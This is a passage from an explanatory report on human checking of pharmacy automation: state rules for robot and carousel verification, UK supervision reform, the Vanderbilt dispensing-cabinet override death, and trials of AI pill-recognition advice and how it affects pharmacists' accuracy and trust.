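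A pharmacist must check every drug that a person picks by hand, for instance because the robot is out of service, since the exemption does not cover these. When a robot picks the wrong drug, it usually has a fault that someone can trace and repair, but testing the robot cannot predict when a technician will reach into the wrong bin. Staff pick the most drugs by hand when the robot is down, so pharmacists have the most to check when the department is already behind. A hospital that has cut its staffing to suit normal running will find this difficult.

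Pharmacists must also verify every intravenous drug that a robot mixes. A barcode can identify the ingredients, but it can't show whether the robot drew up the right amount of each.

If staff find that the robot has picked the wrong drug, the pharmacy must find and correct the cause before it returns the robot to full operation. It must then record the investigation and its outcome. Quarterly reports list every discrepancy and a running total since the robot went into use. Correcting the cause protects later patients as well, but the pharmacy cannot make full use of the robot while it investigates, so a manager under pressure may be tempted to treat a wrong pick as a one-off.

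### Carousels and the daily 5%

A medication carousel rotates its shelves to bring the right one to a technician, who takes the drug by hand and scans it. Virginia does not require a pharmacist to verify each drug from a hospital carousel if a pharmacist has verified the order, the technician scans every unit, and a nurse scans every unit again before giving it to the patient. The nurse may skip the scan in an emergency.

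If a hospital can't scan every unit, two technicians may check them. Each looks at every unit and scans one unit of each drug. If a technician takes a drug by hand without any scanning, a pharmacist has to verify it.

The technician's scan and the nurse's scan both compare a barcode with the same database. If someone has linked a barcode to the wrong drug in that database, the error will pass both scans. Virginia therefore has a pharmacist verify each barcode when it enters the database. A pharmacist must also check a random 5% of the drugs that staff prepare with the carousel each day.

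Suppose a hospital prepares 1,000 items a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. If the pharmacist checks 50 items a day, each day's sample has a 5% chance of including the wrong one. On average, the pharmacist first finds an error after about 20 days, by which time about 19 other wrong items have left the pharmacy. In more than one month in five, the pharmacist will find no errors (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). These figures assume that the pharmacist recognises every wrong item in the sample. If the pharmacist recognises only 80% of them, the average wait rises to 25 days.

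The sample therefore does almost nothing to protect an individual patient, but it is much better at revealing that the process has broken down. If someone loads a common drug into the wrong place and 2% of each day's items are wrong, a daily sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one wrong item on the first day (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and about an 87% chance by the end of the second.

Small hospitals find faults later if they check a fixed percentage of items. A hospital that prepares 100 items a day has to check only five, so with the same 2% fault it has about a 10% chance of finding an error each day and would take ten days on average to find one. Requiring a minimum number of checks, such as 50 or the whole day's output if that is smaller, would add little work for a small hospital and reveal such faults much sooner.

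The pharmacist who does the daily check also has to keep looking carefully. If one item in 1,000 is wrong, a pharmacist who checks 50 items a day will see about one error a month, and errors that rare make people slow to report what they see. To keep the pharmacist attentive, a colleague could occasionally add a known wrong item to the sample, as long as someone makes sure it is removed afterward.

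### Wisconsin's 2,500 verifications

Wisconsin lets a machine do the product verification itself. The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Automated technology product verification* requires the machine to read barcodes or similar codes and to be in a licensed pharmacy. Before relying on the machine, the pharmacy must have it make at least 2,500 verifications and have a pharmacist audit every one. The machine qualifies if at least 99.8% are accurate, which allows five errors in 2,500. It must qualify again after any software upgrade, or after any repair to a relevant part that goes beyond routine maintenance.

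The rule covers only drugs in the manufacturer's original package or in a package that a pharmacist has made sure is labelled correctly. A pharmacist must also review the therapy, and someone authorised to give drugs in the institution must administer the dose, so a vial that a patient takes home doesn't qualify. Nurses know what drug to expect and may notice a strange tablet, but patients at home often have nothing to compare it with.

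The test began in a pilot that ran from October 2016. The board's *Automated Technology Final Check Pilot Program Information* (2016) states that the purpose was to free pharmacists for other patient care, not to reduce their number. Pharmacies had to report each year how many errors their audits found and how many pharmacist hours they had moved to other work. The board's explanation of the permanent rule, in its *Order of the Pharmacy Examining Board Adopting Rules*, gives none of these figures and says only that the board found the pilot's procedures sufficient for public safety.

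Neighbouring states had different rules by then. Illinois, Michigan and Minnesota did not allow a machine to verify products. Iowa allowed it with barcode scanning if the product was already in stock in its final form and staff only had to add the patient's label. A pharmacist checked anything that needed more handling.

### What 99.8% can hide

If one fill in 1,000 is wrong and the pharmacy plants no errors for the test, 2,500 fills will include two or three wrong ones on average. A machine that approves everything will miss them and still be 99.9% accurate. Since the test allows five errors, this machine would pass about 96% of the time.

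A better machine could fail if it catches every wrong fill but also stops four correct ones in every 1,000. The rule doesn't specify whether those stops count as errors. If the pharmacy counts them, the machine will make about ten errors in 2,500 fills and pass only about 7% of the time. Each stop would take a pharmacist a few seconds to resolve, while the other machine's errors would reach patients.

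The test therefore gives information about the machine's specificity but almost none about its sensitivity, because there are too few wrong fills to measure it.

The board's test shows little about what the machine would do if filling got worse, which is when pharmacies need the check most. In the board's defence, patients care whether they get the right drug, not which check ensured it. If a machine could approve everything and be wrong only once in 1,000 times, the test has at least confirmed that filling was accurate during those weeks. Barcode readers also tend not to approve everything, because they compare two codes by a fixed rule.

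The pharmacy could easily make the test far more useful by planting wrong items among the 2,500, which is safe because a pharmacist audits every one. A machine that approves everything would then fail. If the machine catches all of 50 planted errors, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of errors of that kind. If it catches all of 300 planted errors, the figure is 99%.

The planted errors should also vary, because a wrong strength, a wrong form and an expired package each test something different. The pharmacy should include at least one package with the right barcode and the wrong tablet inside. A barcode reader will certainly pass it, which would show staff that only a person, or a device that examines the tablets themselves, can catch that mistake.

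With no errors in 2,500 verifications, the true error rate could still be about one in 830. For a machine that checks 1,000 items a day, that would be more than one error daily.

### Whose name goes in the record

Wisconsin's final-check rule requires the prescription record to identify the pharmacist responsible for each part of the check. Whose name to record is less obvious when a machine verifies the product. During the pilot program, the board treated the machine's checks as acts that the supervising pharmacist had delegated.

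A draft revision before the board's rules committee in February 2026 would replace "pharmacist" with "individual", since trained technicians now do some of this work. The draft would require pharmacies to name the technician who performed the check, even when a machine had performed it, according to the meeting papers in the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Pharmacy Rules Committee of the Pharmacy Examining Board* (2026). The Pharmacy Society of Wisconsin pointed this out and asked the board to require the supervising pharmacist's name instead.

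The society's wording is better, because a technician who did not do the check could neither explain nor correct it. The supervising pharmacist did not do the check either, but can at least order the machine's revalidation or take it out of use. The record should also include the machine and its software version, so that the pharmacy can trace everything the machine approved if a fault is found.

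### Changing the people instead in the United Kingdom

The American rules mostly ask when a machine may replace a pharmacist's look at the product. The United Kingdom has recently changed which people may do the work without a pharmacist supervising them directly. The government published draft legislation on 17 July 2025, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Draft legislation sets out future of pharmacy supervision* (2025) lists its three main changes:

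- A pharmacist may authorise a pharmacy technician to prepare, assemble, dispense, sell and supply medicines, or to supervise others who do.
- Any member of the pharmacy team may hand out a checked and bagged prescription while the pharmacist is absent.
- Pharmacy technicians may supervise the preparation of medicines in hospital aseptic facilities, where staff make sterile products such as injections.

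The final legislation appeared on 10 December 2025 and takes effect in two stages, according to *Supervision* (2024, since updated), a page by the pharmacy owners' body Community Pharmacy England. Merron told members of the House of Lords in *Letter from Baroness Merron SI Debate* that ministers need separate legislation to apply the measures in Northern Ireland.

The second change removes an inconsistency that The Pharmaceutical Journal's *What will the latest proposals on pharmacy supervision mean for the profession?* describes. A delivery driver could already hand a bag of medicines to a patient at home, but a pharmacist had to supervise staff who handed over the same bag in the pharmacy. The old rule probably caught few misfills, because nobody can see the tablets in a sealed bag. But it kept a pharmacist nearby to answer questions, and patients sometimes discover a mistake by asking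 why their tablets have changed colour.

The government received 5,054 replies to its consultation, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pharmacy supervision*. Most pharmacy technicians welcomed the changes. Respondents disagreed about aseptic facilities, where technicians would not need a pharmacist's authorisation but a chief pharmacist must still oversee the service. Every retail pharmacy must still have a responsible pharmacist, according to the department's *Pharmacy supervision consultation*.

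Supporters and critics disagree about what will happen to the time this saves. The government wants pharmacists to use more of their clinical training. In the House of Lords, Lord Scriven feared that the reform would become a way to cut what the state pays for dispensing. Merron replied that the department would consult Community Pharmacy England on any change to the fees, which leaves a cut possible. Wisconsin's pilot program usefully addressed the same worry by requiring pharmacies to count the hours they moved to patient care.

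### Dispensing cabinets on the ward

An automated dispensing cabinet is a locked, computer-controlled unit that stores drugs on a hospital ward for nurses to take doses from. In normal use, a doctor enters an order and a pharmacist reviews it. The drug then appears on that patient's list at the cabinet, the nurse selects it, and the cabinet opens the drawer or pocket that holds it.

The pharmacist who reviews the order never sees the drug the nurse takes from the cabinet. The cabinet has to match that drug to the order, which works only if the drawer holds the right drug. Under Virginia's rules on carousels, a technician scans each unit before it leaves the pharmacy for the cabinet. If nurses on the ward cannot scan the drug before giving it to the patient, a technician must scan each unit again while loading the cabinet.

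Most cabinets also have an override, which lets a nurse take out certain drugs before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. It is there for emergencies, such as when a patient has stopped breathing and can't wait for a review. But with the override on, the nurse can search beyond the patient's own list and take out any drug on the override list, whether or not the doctor ordered it.

### The death at Vanderbilt

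On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was due for a scan after a brain bleed. She was anxious about the scanner, so a doctor ordered midazolam, a sedative with the brand name Versed. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to a cabinet to get it.

She typed "VE", the first two letters of midazolam's brand name, but the cabinet was searching by generic name and did not show the drug. She switched to the override, searched again and took the drug that came up, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Doctors give it only to patients on a ventilator or about to go on one.

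Vaught had several chances to notice that she had the wrong drug. Vecuronium comes as a powder that the nurse has to mix, while midazolam comes as a liquid, and the vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. She injected it and left. No monitor was tracking Murphey's breathing, and when staff found her unresponsive, perhaps half an hour later, she had suffered brain damage. She died the next day.

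A pharmacist had approved the midazolam order minutes before Vaught used the override, according to the timeline federal inspectors later compiled. The pharmacist's check had worked, in that it covered the right drug for the right patient, but the override let Vaught open a drawer that did not match the approved order. Checking the stock would not have helped either, because the cabinet held the drugs its screen showed.

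Scanning the vial against the order would have exposed the mistake, but the imaging area had no barcode scanner. Virginia's rules rely on the same bedside scan to justify leaving the pharmacist out, and that justification depends on nurses being able to scan everywhere they give drugs.

In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. She admitted her mistakes, but her defence argued that the hospital had made overrides routine while it dealt with computer problems. Kaiser Health News reported that staff had used at least 20 overrides in three days of Murphey's care. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital. Vaught had more control over what happened than the pilots of Flight 447, so she only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. But staff who override the cabinet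 20 times for one patient will stop seeing the override as a warning.

### Safeguards since then

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, recommends that cabinets require users to type at least the first five letters of a drug's name. A nurse who types "VERSE" cannot reach vecuronium. The two largest American cabinet makers, Omnicell and BD, have since offered this kind of search, but cabinets with older software or the setting turned off may still accept fewer letters. Five letters don't separate every pair of drugs, since "HYDRO" brings up both hydrocodone and hydromorphone, two opioids of very different strength.

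The institute also advises hospitals to limit which drugs nurses can take by override, and to keep paralysing drugs separate, in lidded pockets or in sealed kits for putting a patient on a ventilator. An emergency team may need one of these drugs within a minute or two, so removing them from every cabinet would be too strict. A sealed kit keeps the drug available to that team, and a nurse looking for a sedative is much less likely to open it by mistake.

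Barcode scanning outside the wards, such as in imaging departments, would catch more kinds of error than either measure because it compares the vial itself with the order. It doesn't help when there is no order to scan against, as in a true emergency, so some hospitals ask a second nurse to witness certain overrides. The witness should read the vial before hearing what it is supposed to contain, or the second check will largely repeat the first.

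Pharmacists can also review overrides afterwards, which is a much better use of their time than checking a random sample. If nurses on several wards take 1,000 doses a day, 30 of them by override, a pharmacist who looks at all 30 the next morning checks fewer doses than the 50 in a 5% sample and sees every one that went out without a review. The pharmacist can check whether each drug had been ordered and whether the patient's condition justified the hurry. If most of the 30 were ordinary drugs that a doctor had ordered hours earlier, nurses are probably using the override because the pharmacy is slow or the search doesn't find what they type, both of which the hospital can fix.

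## How pharmacists decide when AI also checks the pills

If a technician fills a robot's storage cell with the wrong tablets, scanning the vial's label will not reveal the error, but software that recognises tablets in a photograph might. Where the rules still require a pharmacist to verify the product, this software can only advise, so its value depends on how the pharmacist uses the advice. A group at the University of Michigan has built such software and tested it with pharmacists in a simulation of the task.

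### The task and the two displays

The pharmacist sees a reference image of the prescribed drug on the left of the screen and a photograph of the filled vial's contents on the right. The correct response is to accept the vial if both show the same drug and reject it if they don't. The photographs came from a mail-order pharmacy, where a robot counts tablets into a vial, labels it, photographs the contents and caps it.

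This check is only product verification. If a technician entered the wrong drug, the reference image will show that drug too, so the check can't reveal the error. The pharmacist also can't tip the tablets out, so a wrong tablet at the bottom of the vial may stay hidden.

The software identifies the drug in the photograph and compares it with the one prescribed. It shows the result in four boxes, for the tablet's imprint, colour, shape and score line. Four green ticks mean "accept", and any red cross means "reject". A second version adds a histogram that shows how certain the prediction is. The software makes 50 predictions for each photograph, switching off random parts of its network each time. The histogram has a single green peak if the predictions agree and spreads out in several colours if they differ.

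In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 15 pharmacists to see the plain verdict and 15 to see the verdict with the histogram. Each pharmacist checked 100 vials with AI and 100 without, and the order of the two sets was randomized. Each set contained 24 misfills.

The software normally identifies 98.46% of photographs correctly, so it would make only one or two mistakes in 100 ordinary checks. To see how pharmacists responded to its mistakes, the researchers included more photographs it had got wrong, which lowered its accuracy to 79%. In three cases it named the wrong drug but still flagged that the vial did not hold the prescribed one, so its advice was right 82 times in 100.

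### What the 30 pharmacists did

The table gives the share of correct decisions. The unaided column has one figure for all misfills and one for all correct fills.

| Vial and advice | Vials per pharmacist | Plain verdict | With histogram | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfill, AI says reject | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Misfill, AI says accept | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Correct fill, AI says accept | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
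| Correct fill, AI says reject | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% |

Overall, pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time unaided, 94.2% with the plain verdict and 93.1% with the histogram. The histogram group did better than the plain-verdict group in three of the four situations but slightly worse overall, because the fourth situation made up 60 of the 100 checks.

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protects against wrong advice to approve a misfill. But each pharmacist saw only two such vials, so the 76.7% and 83.3% appear to be 23 and 25 correct judgements out of 30. Everyone saw the same two vials, so one confusing photograph could have lowered both figures. Even if the 30 judgements were independent, 23 correct would be compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 88%. The trial therefore can't show that wrong advice to approve made pharmacists less accurate than they were unaided,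 or that the histogram helped them resist it.

There is more evidence on false flags, with 240 judgements in each group. Pharmacists working unaided accepted 94.6% of correct fills. When the software wrongly flagged correct fills, pharmacists accepted only 81.2% in one group and 86.2% in the other.

The unaided checks used different pills from the AI-aided ones. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, explain that this was meant to prevent one set of checks from influencing the other. However, some of the difference between aided and unaided accuracy could then come from the pills. The researchers could have controlled for this by giving half of the pharmacists the first set of pills with AI and the other half the second set with AI.

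The two AI groups saw identical vials but were made up of different pharmacists. The histogram group was about seven years younger on average, and only one of its members had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. Lester and colleagues combine the unaided results of all 30 pharmacists, so readers can't tell whether one group was better to begin with.

### Which misfills got through

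In the plain-verdict group, pharmacists accepted about 34 misfills in 360 judgements. The software had correctly flagged about 27 of these and wrongly approved the other seven. Pharmacists therefore let through more misfills by dismissing correct flags than by following wrong approvals, partly because the software flagged far more misfills than it missed. They had some reason to doubt the flags, since 16 of every 38 were false.

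If the pharmacy had always followed the software's verdict, it would have caught 22 of the 24 misfills (91.7%) but also rejected 21% of the correct fills. The plain-verdict group caught 90.5% of the misfills and rejected 4.6% of the correct fills. In this experiment, the pharmacists mainly helped by clearing false alarms and did not catch more misfills than the software would have alone.

### When the advice is worth having

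The benefit depends on how good the software is. Suppose it flags a share *s* of the misfills. If pharmacists respond as they did in the trial, their catch rate with the plain verdict is:

0.918*s* + 0.767(1 − *s*)

In the trial, *s* was 22/24, which gives a catch rate of 90.5%. The catch rate falls below the unaided 81.2% only if *s* is under about 0.30. That threshold is uncertain because it depends on the catch rate for misfills that the software approves, which was 23 out of 30 judgements. If the true rate for those misfills were 59%, the threshold would be about 0.68, but the overall catch rate at the trial's value of *s* would still be 89%.

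With the histogram, the catch rate is 0.961*s* + 0.833(1 − *s*), or 95.0% in the trial. On these figures, it doesn't fall below the unaided rate, whatever the value of *s*.

The cost is the number of correct fills that pharmacists reject. If the software wrongly flags a share *f* of them, the share that pharmacists reject is:

- with the plain verdict, 0.008(1 − *f*) + 0.188*f*
- with the histogram, 0.059(1 − *f*) + 0.138*f*

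In the trial, *f* was 16/76, which gives needless rejection rates of 4.6% with the plain verdict and 7.6% with the histogram, compared with 5.4% unaided. The plain verdict reduces needless rejections as long as *f* is below about 0.26. The histogram increases them even if the software never raises a false flag.

In signal detection terms, pharmacists discriminated almost equally well with the two displays, with a d′ of about 3.0 for the plain verdict and 3.1 for the histogram. The criterion moved from 0.19 to −0.11, so the histogram mainly made pharmacists more willing to reject. Lester and colleagues similarly say that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists cautious. They think the safety gained is worth the extra checks.

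That is persuasive at the trial's misfill rate, where the histogram group rejected about two more correct fills for each extra misfill caught. It is less clear when misfills are rare. Suppose 10,000 vials include 10 misfills, and the software flags 98% of the misfills and 1.5% of the correct fills. The trial's response rates then give:

| | Misfills caught | Correct fills rejected |
|---|---|---|
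| Unaided | 8.1 | about 540 |
| Plain verdict | 9.1 | about 110 |
| With histogram | 9.6 | about 600 |

The histogram now leads to more than 1,100 extra rejections for each extra misfill caught. Rechecking those vials at ten seconds each would take about three hours. A pharmacy might accept that for drugs that are dangerous to the wrong patient, but probably not for every vial.

### Why a working pharmacy would differ

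This calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that pharmacists respond to each kind of advice the same way regardless of how often misfills occur or how accurate the software is.

The trial's misfill rate of 24% was far higher than any in practice. The abstract of the NIH grant that funded the project, *Preventing medication dispensing errors in pharmacy practice with interpretable machine intelligence* (2022), puts dispensing errors at 0.06% of prescriptions, while Lester and colleagues cite 1.5% and Tsai and colleagues cite 2.4%. These estimates cover different kinds of error, and none measures how often misfills reach the pharmacist's check. The average community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so the lowest estimate would mean about one error every ten days and the highest about 29 a week.

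People are more reluctant to report targets that are rare, so pharmacists in a real pharmacy would probably reject far fewer correct fills than the table suggests, and also catch fewer misfills, with or without AI. They might also dismiss more of the software's flags, because a smaller share would be right. In the trial, 22 of 38 flags were right, compared with only about one in 16 for the 10,000 vials above, even though the software there is much more accurate.

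The trial also could not show whether months of correct approvals would make pharmacists check less, because a session lasted about an hour and the software made frequent mistakes. After each AI-assisted check, pharmacists learned whether they had been right (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*). In practice, a pharmacist who misses a filling error may hear of it only if the patient notices.

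### Where the pharmacists looked

Tsai and colleagues used webcams to track the eye movements of the same 30 pharmacists. With either display, the pharmacists looked first at the four boxes in about 42% of checks. When the display included the histogram, they looked at the histogram last in about half of checks.

Pharmacists did not spend less time looking at the tablets when the AI gave a plain verdict. They looked at the photograph of the vial for a median of 0.80 seconds both with the verdict and without AI, and for 0.92 seconds with the histogram. In the mammography studies, by contrast, radiologists using AI spent less time on areas the software had not flagged. A vial is much smaller than a mammogram, and there is little to search.

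Pharmacists looked at the photograph for 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong, compared with 0.81 seconds when it was right. Tsai and colleagues attribute the difference to extra mental work caused by unhelpful advice. However, 16 of the 18 wrong recommendations wrongly flagged a problem, which gave pharmacists a good reason to look again. The photographs that the software misjudges may also take people longer to check, with or without advice.

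Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists with the histogram decided about 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those with the plain verdict, depending on the situation. Oddly, they were faster overall but spent longer looking at the photograph. Both results could be right, because the eye-tracking figures cover only a second or two of checks that took about five seconds or more. The age difference between the groups might also explain some of the speed difference. The plain verdict saved no time over working unaided in any situation, which matters to a pharmacy that wants the software for speed.

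### Trust and accuracy

Pharmacists in the trial also rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after every check that used it. Kim and colleagues report that trust was higher at the end of the session with the histogram than without it. The evidence is weak, because the p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-tailed test and would be about 0.07 on the usual two-tailed test. Average trust over the whole session was 76.9 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

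When the software correctly flagged a misfill, trust rose from the previous check in the plain-verdict group but fell in the histogram group. The histogram was spread out for 16 of these 22 vials, and pharmacists said that a spread-out histogram made them slow down or check again. Yet the histogram group caught 96.1% of the misfills that the software correctly flagged. Their trust fell while the display was helping them, so a department that judged the display by trust ratings could reach the wrong conclusion.

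When the software wrongly approved a misfill, by contrast, Kim and colleagues say the histogram showed high certainty. Trust fell more sharply in the histogram group once pharmacists learned of the mistake, but they had already made their decision. The histogram couldn't have warned them beforehand, which is another reason to doubt that it explains the difference between 23 and 25 correct judgements.

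In a study reported by Drug Topics (2026), older and more experienced pharmacists were the most inclined to trust AI and automation. In the Michigan trial, the plain-verdict group was older than the other group, but the two did not differ reliably in their general trust in automation.

### Advice before or after the decision

In September 2026 the Michigan group published a second experiment, on when to show the advice, in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026). Fifty pharmacists checked 100 vials in each of three ways. In one, they saw the four boxes from the start. In another, they decided first, and if the software disagreed, a message asked them to confirm or change their answer. In the third, they worked without AI. The researchers again lowered the software's accuracy to about 79%.

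The paper reports that when the software wrongly rejected a correct fill, pharmacists' trust in it fell by an average of 17.8 points on a 100-point scale if they had decided first and 16.0 if they had seen the advice from the start. This difference is small, and there was no reliable difference in the other three situations.

Pharmacists' trust in the software changed much more after checks in which a message appeared than after checks in which the software agreed with them and showed no message. Kim and colleagues suggest that interruptions that challenge an expert are especially damaging. But about four in five of the messages were wrong, because the researchers had made the software err often and the pharmacists were usually right on their own. More accurate software would wrongly challenge pharmacists far less often, though each wrong message might surprise them more.

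Higher trust would not show that either arrangement catches more misfills. According to Syfrah (2024), a site that reproduces trial registrations, the study's primary outcomes include accuracy and reaction time, and results were posted in November 2025. Kim and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on eye-tracking and the participants' characteristics, but a paper comparing accuracy under the two arrangements does not seem to have appeared yet. Evidence from other fields is mixed, as it was for radiologists who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's.

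The trust paper does contain some evidence about accuracy, because it counts how often the software agreed or disagreed with pharmacists' first decisions. Its table appears to have swapped the counts for the software's two kinds of mistake. It lists roughly ten times as many wrongly approved misfills as false flags, although the experiment included about three times as many false flags. With those counts switched back, pharmacists' first decisions on misfills were:

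| Misfills | Rejected by the pharmacist at first | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognised | 950 of 1,045 | 91% |
| The software missed | 68 of 90 | 76% |

These figures are approximate because the researchers excluded checks that were followed by extreme changes in trust. They suggest that pharmacists and software tend to miss the same vials. In this experiment, 93% of the software's mistakes involved confusing tablets of the same colour and shape, which people also find hard to tell apart. If pharmacists miss 24% of the misfills that the software misses, but only 9% of the others, the two checks together are considerably weaker than two independent checks would be.

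The 76% is also nearly the same as the 76.7% in the earlier trial, where pharmacists saw the software's wrong approval before deciding. Those pharmacists may have missed the misfills because the tablets looked alike, not because the advice misled them.

The counts cover only the pharmacists' first decisions. They don't show how many of the 95 misfills that pharmacists had accepted were rejected after the software flagged them, or how many of the 68 they had rightly rejected were accepted after the software wrongly marked them as correct.

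## The three roles compared, and the choices in setting one up

The table compares a pilot in cruise, a radiologist who reads screening mammograms with AI, and a pharmacist who is responsible for vials that a robot fills. It shows the usual arrangement, but local rules can change several entries.

| | Pilot | Radiologist | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person watches | Flightpath, automatic modes, fuel and systems | Each woman's images, with the software's score or marks | Each finished vial, or the robot's stock and a sample of its output |
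| How often the person must decide | Seldom, with routine checks at each waypoint | For every woman, often within a minute | For every vial, or at every test of the robot |
| Time available to act | From seconds in a stall to tens of minutes after a wrong entry | As long as the workload allows | Until the vial leaves the pharmacy |
| Evidence the machine did not use | Controllers, the printed flight plan, separate instruments | Sometimes earlier images or the woman's symptoms | The tablets and the original prescription |
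| If the person does nothing | The aircraft flies on | The report usually waits | The prescription usually waits |
| Whether work can stop safely | No, the aircraft has to land first | Yes, except for urgent scans | Yes, except for urgent drugs |
| Who else checks | The other pilot and, over land, often a controller | A second radiologist in much of Europe, often nobody in the US | Technicians, and a nurse in hospital or the patient at home |
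| How soon an error comes to light | Usually on the same flight | Months or years later, or never | In seconds if someone opens the vial, otherwise days later or never |

The roles differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. If pilots stop paying attention, the autopilot keeps flying the path they last gave it, as it did for the crew that flew past Minneapolis. An unsigned report or an unreleased prescription usually waits, so an absent radiologist or pharmacist causes a delay. But this doesn't protect patients from carelessness, since a radiologist can sign and release 60 reports without looking properly.

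Some radiology and pharmacy systems don't wait for a person to approve their work. If software reports normal X-rays by itself, or a robot's vials leave the pharmacy without an inspection, an error goes through unless someone steps in, as it does in an aircraft. A manager who switches from checking every item to checking a sample therefore changes what happens when nobody steps in, as well as the workload.

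A pilot cannot pause the flight to think. Gaube and colleagues note in their framework's worked example on air traffic control that aircraft cannot stop in mid-air either. They add that many control centres keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft. A cockpit needs a similar fallback, which in practice means a simpler autopilot mode or a pilot who has recently practised flying by hand.

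Radiologists rarely discover their mistakes soon enough to learn from them, and they may learn little even from a later diagnosis. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 cases (31.1%). In the other 82, they saw nothing abnormal, even though they knew a cancer had followed.

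The row on evidence covers whether the monitor has information that the automated system lacks. A pharmacist who opens a vial has evidence that a barcode reader lacks, but loses this advantage when working from a photograph that the software has also analysed. Radiologists mostly work from the same images as the software.

### Which errors the person must catch

Anyone setting up a monitoring role should first list the errors the machine is likely to make and the evidence that would reveal each one. If the person monitoring won't have that evidence, they cannot catch the error. If a simple rule can detect the error, an automatic alarm will catch it more reliably than a person. For example, an alarm can check whether fuel used and fuel remaining add up to the fuel at departure.

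Gaube and colleagues distinguish three possible aims of oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. The next is error detection, in which the person finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person overrides the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, so that the two together do better than either would separately.

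Each of these needs different preparation, so it matters which one an organisation wants. Handover requires a person who already knows the situation and can do the work without the machine. Error detection requires a person who has something to compare the output with. A hospital that buys software to help its radiologists find more cancers than they find alone is hoping for synergy, and the chest X-ray experiments showed that accurate advice does not guarantee it.

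A broad instruction, such as "catch anything that is wrong", covers failures that nobody foresaw, but it also makes the person responsible for errors they had no way to see. A narrow instruction, such as "confirm that these tablets are the prescribed drug", is easier to teach and test, but the person may ignore other problems. A sensible compromise is a short list of required checks and explicit permission to stop for any other reason.

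### Every case, a sample or a sorted subset

Suppose a machine handles 10,000 items a day and 10 of them are faulty. Each check takes ten seconds and catches 81% of the faulty items it covers, which is the rate at which unaided pharmacists rejected misfills in the trial by Lester and colleagues. Those pharmacists also rejected 5.4% of the correct fills. At these rates, three ways of choosing what to check give:

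| What the person checks | Items | Time | Faulty items included | Faulty items caught | Good items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 27.8 hours | 10 | 8.1 | about 540 |
| A random 5% | 500 | 1.4 hours | 0.5 | 0.4 | about 27 |
| The riskiest tenth, if it holds 9 of the 10 | 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 9 | 7.3 | about 54 |

Checking everything needs no assumption about where the faults are, but it takes a lot of people. Lester and colleagues cite research in which pharmacists spent 30 to 48% of their time verifying medicines, or 2.4 to 3.8 hours of an eight-hour day. At that rate, 27.8 hours of checking would occupy between seven and 12 pharmacists, while checking only the riskiest tenth would occupy about one.

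On an average day, the random sample misses more than nine of the 10 faulty items. Like the daily 5% check of hospital carousels, it mainly helps people notice that something has changed.

Checking the riskiest tenth of items catches nearly as many faults as checking everything, in a tenth of the time. This advantage depends entirely on how many faulty items the sorting puts in that tenth. The checker catches 81% of them on average, which is about 6.5 if there are eight and about four if there are five. If there is only one, the average catch is 0.8, the same as for a tenth chosen at random.

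Sorting can be quite good in practice. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a commercial program on mammograms that Norwegian radiologists had read between 2004 and 2021. The 10% of examinations with the highest scores contained 80.1% of all the cancers found at screening or diagnosed between rounds. In the example, sorting that well would let the checker catch 6.5 of the 10 faulty items.

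However, the top tenth held 92.8% of the cancers that the radiologists had found at screening, but only 38.2% of the interval cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an analysis of 1,254 cancers from the same screening programme, reports that similar shares received the top score, 92.7% and 40.0%. If all 10 faulty items were as hard to sort as interval cancers, the checker would catch about three. That comparison is harsh, because many interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier image. Still, an organisation that tests its sorting only on faults its staff already find will overestimate how well the sorting works.

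If the risk score comes from the machine that the person is checking, faults the machine misses will get low scores and end up in the nine-tenths that nobody looks at. Software that confuses two round white tablets, for example, may give the wrong vial a low risk score. A pharmacy can reduce this problem by also choosing vials for review using information the software doesn't use, for instance by including vials from a newly filled cell, drugs with similar names and anything a technician picked by hand.

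One of the remaining 9,000 items in the example is faulty. Checking them all would take 25 hours a day, or about 31 hours of work for each fault caught. This may be worthwhile if a fault can kill someone, but hardly if it only causes a minor inconvenience.

A quicker option is to check the riskiest tenth and a random 5% of the rest, which adds 450 items and 75 minutes. The extra sample shows whether the organisation can trust the sorting. Over 30 days, it would turn up about one fault if the sorting works as intended, but about six if the top tenth holds only five of the 10 faulty items.

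These figures assume the checker still catches 81% of faulty items when they are rare, which is probably too optimistic. Sorting also helps with this, because a checker who works through the riskiest tenth meets a faulty item about once in 111 items instead of once in 1,000.

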